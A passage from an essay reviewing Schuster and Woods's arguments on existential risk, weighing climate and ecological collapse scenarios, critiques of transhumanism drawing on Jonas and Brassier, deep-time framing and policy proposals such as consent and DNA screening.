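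The group admits that the estimate is rough and probably leaves out some services. Its example of the Netherlands, which is still rich with only about 15 percent of its original biodiversity, also has a problem, because the Dutch can import food and timber from ecosystems elsewhere and the planet as a whole can't. But overturning the conclusion would require showing how the losses could reach the last few percent of species, and the group thinks only a bigger disaster, such as a war, could cause losses that large.

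The same group campaigns for biodiversity and calls it one of the most beautiful things in the universe. So a person can think ecological collapse has only a tiny chance of ending humanity and still think that preventing it matters a great deal. Schuster and Woods don't need the extinction argument either, if they can persuade people that other species matter for their own sake.

### Direct and indirect routes

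Experts disagree about climate change partly because they expect the danger to come from different sources. Warming depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit and on climate sensitivity, which is how much the temperature would eventually rise if the amount in the air doubled. Without feedbacks, a doubling would add about 1.2°C, but water vapour and clouds raise the figure. When Ord wrote his book, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, which left about one chance in six that the true value was higher. The panel has since narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C. Ord also thinks emissions are heading for somewhere between the two lowest of the four pathways climate scientists originally used. He concludes that the existential risk has fallen, since most of it lay in the extremes.

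Kemp cites the same narrower range but is less comforted. He points out that total emissions so far had followed the worst pathway most closely, and that even 2°C of warming could be catastrophic in the wrong conditions. Evidence against extreme heat is very good news if only extreme heat can cause human extinction, but it is much less reassuring if moderate warming can also do so by starting wars and famines.

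Kemp accuses Ord of answering an easier question than the one he set himself. Ord asked whether the direct effects of warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but people could die out even if parts of it remained habitable. McLaughlin makes much the same criticism of Ord's view that even 13°C of warming would be unlikely to pose a direct existential risk. McLaughlin considers an indirect catastrophe much more likely than a direct one, though he doesn't assume that climate change will probably cause extinction. This is a fair criticism of the climate row in Ord's table, but less so of Ord himself, given what he told Fitch about risk factors.

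McLaughlin also notices a difference in tone. William MacAskill, another prominent longtermist, writes that "we are making great progress on climate change", while philosophers of climate justice describe the same record as a shameful failure. Both sides know that the world will miss its targets, but MacAskill compares the present with a worse future that now looks less likely, while the philosophers compare it with what rich countries owed to everyone else.

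Some historical evidence supports the indirect view. Kemp describes Caracol, a Maya city that came through one drought with few signs of trouble but fell into a rapid, lasting crisis during another of similar severity. The main difference seems to have been that war and inequality were already destabilizing the city when the second drought came. He concludes that "no single hazard is an existential risk", because the outcome also depends on how vulnerable people are and how they respond. This conclusion is close to Woods's idea of an assemblage.

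Kemp illustrates the point with a story set in 2075. Warming has reached 4°C, partly because AI systems used more energy than anyone expected. After a hurricane strikes New York, NATO begins spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The spraying raises international tensions, a nuclear war breaks out, and the nuclear winter disables the spraying system. Once the smoke from the war clears, the warming the particles had masked returns within decades. Meanwhile, a modified smallpox virus has escaped from an abandoned laboratory, and the last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

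A story like this can show that a chain of events is conceivable, but not that it is likely, and each added link makes the whole chain less probable. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that combined disasters are more dangerous than single ones, but he considers total extinction "a very high bar" even for several at once. Kemp himself says that nobody knows whether ecological breakdown, or any other suspected cause, could end in human extinction. If his story came true, it would be hard to place in a single row of Ord's table.

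## Extinction, deep time and the book's ecological alternative

Nobody has observed the extinction of humanity, so existential risk researchers mostly have to imagine it. Schuster and Woods would rather start from losses that have already happened. Other species have died out, and whole peoples have seen their world end. Their alternative, existential ecology, centers on caring for finite lives that depend on one another.

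### Losses that have already happened

One of their sources is Winona LaDuke, an Anishinaabe environmental activist and writer. On The Good Robot, Schuster summarized her argument that wherever people have driven an animal to extinction, they have also oppressed other people, Indigenous communities in particular. The North American bison fits this pattern well, although it narrowly survived. In the nineteenth century, hunters reduced the herds from tens of millions to about a thousand, destroying the main food supply of the Plains peoples while the United States was forcing them onto reservations.

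The claim is too strong as a universal rule, though. The dodo lived on Mauritius, which had no Indigenous population, and most extinctions in the Earth's history happened before people existed. Schuster needs only the weaker claim that the two kinds of loss often occur together. He also finds it remarkable that so few existential risk researchers mention animals, since animal extinctions are the obvious place to learn how a species disappears.

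Woods makes a similar point about human history. He cites Kyle Whyte's remark that Indigenous peoples have been living through the end of their world for centuries, and argues from it that to talk well about the future, "you have to be doing history". People whose ancestors survived such an ending may know which customs and institutions held a community together. Because extinction leaves no survivors, this history is evidence about collapse and recovery rather than extinction itself.

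The name "existential ecology" resembles a phrase used by Deborah Bird Rose, an anthropologist who wrote about reconciliation between Indigenous people and settlers in Australia. In *Wild Dog Dreaming* (2011) she proposed an "ecological existentialism" with "no telos, no deus ex machina to rescue us", which Schuster and Woods quote in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*. In other words, history has no built-in goal, and no outside power will save us. But people do have their entanglement with a place, a time and many other species, with "all its joys and hazards". Schuster and Woods like that this is available to everyone now and doesn't depend on "trillion-dollar technological industries".

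### Why care might depend on finitude

They find a second source in existentialism. In a fable Nietzsche drafted in 1873, clever animals in a remote corner of the universe invent knowledge and then die when their star cools, and afterwards "nothing will have happened". Nietzsche still thought their lives worth living. The authors take from Martin Heidegger the idea that people are involved with things and with one another from the start, rather than first observing a neutral world and then deciding to care about parts of it.

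Relying on Heidegger is awkward, both because he supported the Nazis and because of problems in his philosophy. Schuster and Woods complain that the human being it describes has no race, sex or parents and never eats. Heidegger also called animals "poor in world", which is a bad starting point for an ecological ethics. So they turn to Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon for an account of people with bodies, and to Rose for an account of other species.

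Their case against transhumanism can be set out in four steps:

1. Living things are finite, and they live only through others. Even a single human body depends on the microbes inside it.
2. Care depends on this, because nobody needs to look after something that can't be harmed or lost.
3. Transhumanists want to replace this fragile condition with a secure one, run by a superior intelligence.
4. They would therefore remove the very thing that makes human life worth protecting.

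Schuster and Woods conclude that for Bostrom "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential". They imagine a superintelligence that makes and unmakes species as it needs them, so that ecology becomes a branch of programming.

The reviewer for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective was right that existential risk and existentialism share a word by coincidence. Schuster and Woods complain that nobody in the field has discussed what "existential" means, but Bostrom simply uses it to mean "concerning existence" and does not draw on Kierkegaard. Fortunately, the four steps don't rely on the word.

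The second and third steps are the problem. Something can be perishable without being as fragile as people are now. For most of human history, around half of all children died before they grew up, and parents in countries where nearly all children now survive don't seem to care less about their children. A person who lived for ten thousand years could still drown, or lose a friend. Schuster and Woods say that even transhuman minds would have to reckon with the end of the universe, so by their own account technology can only postpone death. They also suggest that a chess program that always wins abolishes the game as a game, but computers have been beating world champions since the 1990s and people still enjoy playing each other.

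The argument is stronger against a world in which a superintelligence makes every important decision, because people there might live very long lives and have little left to be responsible for.

Transhumanists would reply that such a world isn't what they want. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) defends transhumanism against two other critics, Adam Kirsch and Adam Becker. He argues that posthumans could keep all human values and add more. He also says they would not have to replace us, since bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells, and birds and lizards survived the spread of mammals. These examples show that a new form of life need not eliminate the old ones, but the closest precedent for a newcomer much more intelligent than its neighbours is *Homo sapiens*, and many of its neighbours have gone extinct.

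### Decisions that nobody can undo

The authors take an argument about responsibility from Hans Jonas, a Jewish philosopher who had studied under Heidegger. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas observed that earlier moral philosophers took the human condition as fixed. Since nobody could destroy it, there was no need for a duty to preserve it. Nuclear weapons, environmental destruction and genetic engineering changed that.

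Jonas thought that evolution had produced beings who can take responsibility, and that their new duty is to make sure such beings continue to exist. In Schuster and Woods's words, "humans ought to maintain the ability to have oughts". On this view, we owe our descendants a future that includes them and in which they can still ask what they ought to do, but not perfection, immortality or the end of all suffering.

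Jonas and Bostrom therefore agree that extinction would be a terrible wrong, Bostrom because of all the lives that would never be lived, and Jonas because nobody would be left to be responsible for anything. Ćirković makes a point similar to Jonas's when he writes that extinction "prevents any and all further choices". Jonas and Bostrom disagree about Bostrom's "crunch", because Jonas asks only that humanity stay human and able to act responsibly for as long as it lasts.

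The philosopher Ray Brassier poses a more radical challenge from the left. Like many transhumanists, he wants to use technology to remake human beings, but for the sake of justice and shared progress. He asks what "exactly is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering, and death" as facts that nobody can change. Schuster and Woods concede that the present human condition isn't sacred, but they reply that a technology powerful enough to remake it might escape anyone's control, leaving people unable to correct their mistakes.

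This is their best argument against transhumanism, because it doesn't require them to show that death is good for us. It also leaves room for compromise, since they say they could welcome some kinds of superintelligence, perhaps even ones that expand the possibilities for care. It brings them closer to Ord than they might like, because his Long Reflection is also meant to keep humanity from settling its future too early. The extinction of any species is the clearest case of a change that nobody can undo.

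### The death of the sun

Another of Brassier's arguments would make all of this pointless. In *Nihil Unbound* he writes that the sun will die, and that even if our descendants escape to other stars, those stars will burn out and matter will disintegrate. He thinks this future extinction "already cancels" the bond between being and meaning that existentialists rely on. Jean-François Lyotard had earlier given a similar speech to a character called "He" in a philosophical dialogue. "He" says that no thought will be left to make sense of the sun's death, so our wars, debates and passions are "dead already".

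In the passage that Schuster and Woods quote, Brassier places the end of matter "one trillion, trillion, trillion" years from now and writes the number as 10¹⁷²⁸. A trillion is 10¹², so a trillion trillion trillion is 10³⁶. He seems to have multiplied the exponents (12 × 12 × 12) instead of adding them. The slip doesn't affect his argument, which would be the same for any date and is therefore a good example of the "timelessness" that Woods criticizes in ideologies of extinction.

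Schuster and Woods answer Brassier partly with physics, but their argument is mistaken. They connect the heat death of the universe, the state in which no usable energy remains, with cosmic inflation, and then point out that some cosmologists dispute inflation. But inflation is a theory about a burst of expansion in the first fraction of a second, while the case for heat death rests on the second law of thermodynamics and on continued expansion. A universe that had never inflated could still end in heat death. Schuster and Woods cite Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok, whose cyclic models would imply a different future for the universe if they were correct, but doubts about inflation don't by themselves show that the universe is cyclic. And the sun will use up its fuel in roughly five billion years whatever happened at the Big Bang. The ALH Online Review, which called Woods and Schuster's book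 "slender but essential", praised their grasp of statistical modelling and continental philosophy, but their cosmology is less reliable.

They also complain that Brassier stops short of the most interesting questions, such as what might come after the end. They could have given a simpler reply, using Thomas Nagel's 1971 point that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now.

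The same reply also works for Bostrom, however. Schuster and Woods accuse people who extend risk management to cosmic scales of "denying the inevitability of extinction". But doctors don't deny death by treating patients who will eventually die. In 2013 Bostrom redefined existential risk in terms of "premature" extinction, which allows for extinction later. His calculations also don't depend on an endless future, since even one century of the civilization he imagines would contain enough people to outweigh almost anything in the present. If that result is unacceptable, the fault must lie in how he values those lives, and the fact that the sun will die doesn't show what that fault is.

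### A hundred thousand years

Schuster and Woods look for a timescale between the next election and the end of the universe. They suggest that it "might almost be better" to frame political theories with arbitrary, mid-length periods, like the hundred thousand years of the nuclear waste store in *Into Eternity*, than with goals such as "safeguarding humanity", which have no date attached. They would reserve deep time for thinking about what it means that life will end at all.

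They recognize that this departs from Jonas, who wrote that there ought to be a world fit for human beings "through all future time". Nobody can literally fulfil that duty, because the Earth won't last. But Jonas also stated it as a prohibition on compromising the conditions for humanity's "indefinite continuation" on Earth. People can obey a prohibition today without promising that anything will last forever. The prohibition also has no cut-off, whereas anyone who adopts a hundred-thousand-year frame has to explain what we owe people born the year after it ends.

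The proposal is also the chapter's clearest link to scale critique. But Woods's own standard is that a timeframe should fit a physical process, and by that standard "arbitrary" is the wrong word for the store's lifespan, which is tied to its waste. A political theorist who uses the same lifespan without the waste has a large round number with no physical process behind it.

Choosing a separate time frame for each hazard would be more faithful to scale critique. A pandemic usually lasts a few years. Some of the carbon dioxide from a power station stays in the air for thousands of years, and biodiversity took millions of years to recover after the great mass extinctions. A frame of a hundred thousand years is far too long for studying a pandemic and too short to cover recovery from a mass extinction.

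Scale critique may apply to "humanity" as well as to time, although Schuster and Woods don't make the connection in this chapter. Bostrom wants humanity to reach "technological maturity", as if it were one person growing up. We know roughly what a child misses by never becoming an adult, but a species has no normal course of life against which to measure such a loss, and its members want different things. Bostrom's humanity looks like the giant person Woods objected to in the Anthropocene, except that it is now given a potential to fulfil rather than blamed for damage. This criticism casts doubt on the part of Bostrom's definition about lost potential, but not on the part about annihilation.

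### From care to policy

Existential ecology gives people reasons to care about a catastrophe, but fewer instructions for preventing one. Schuster and Woods admit that existential thought alone won't stop disasters. They also accept the theorist María Puig de la Bellacasa's warning that care can oppress and exhaust people as well as help them. They reject proposals for pervasive surveillance, which Bostrom has considered, and for "moral bioenhancement", the use of biotechnology to make people behave better. They want new forms of democracy instead, possibly including "a kind of planetary government". In *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, a short essay for CAPAS, a research centre in Heidelberg, Schuster also calls for consent, reciprocity and a fair sharing of burdens, along with renewable energy, more bikes and fresh water for all.

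Consent is most useful as a rule for drastic interventions. Schuster described on the podcast a lecture in which a well-known existential risk scholar discussed making volcanoes erupt on command to cool the planet. Many of these volcanoes are on islands with Indigenous populations, and Schuster heard no mention of asking the people who live next to them. A rule of consent would at least require asking them first. It wouldn't settle what to do if they refused while millions of people elsewhere faced deadly heat.

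Schuster and Woods suggest that the only real way to reduce existential risks may be "to convince everyone to share the planet". But a small group with an engineered virus could do enormous harm even if everyone else agreed. Ćirković raises the same problem for liberal humanists when he asks how they would deal with a fanatic who has weapons of mass destruction. Schuster and Woods reply that surveillance wouldn't catch every such person either and would create its own dangers.

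Governments can instead require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, test sewage for new viruses and keep stocks of masks. They can do this without universal agreement or a superintelligence, but they need money, and Bould complains in his review that spending on borders and the military "massively outstrips" spending on climate change.
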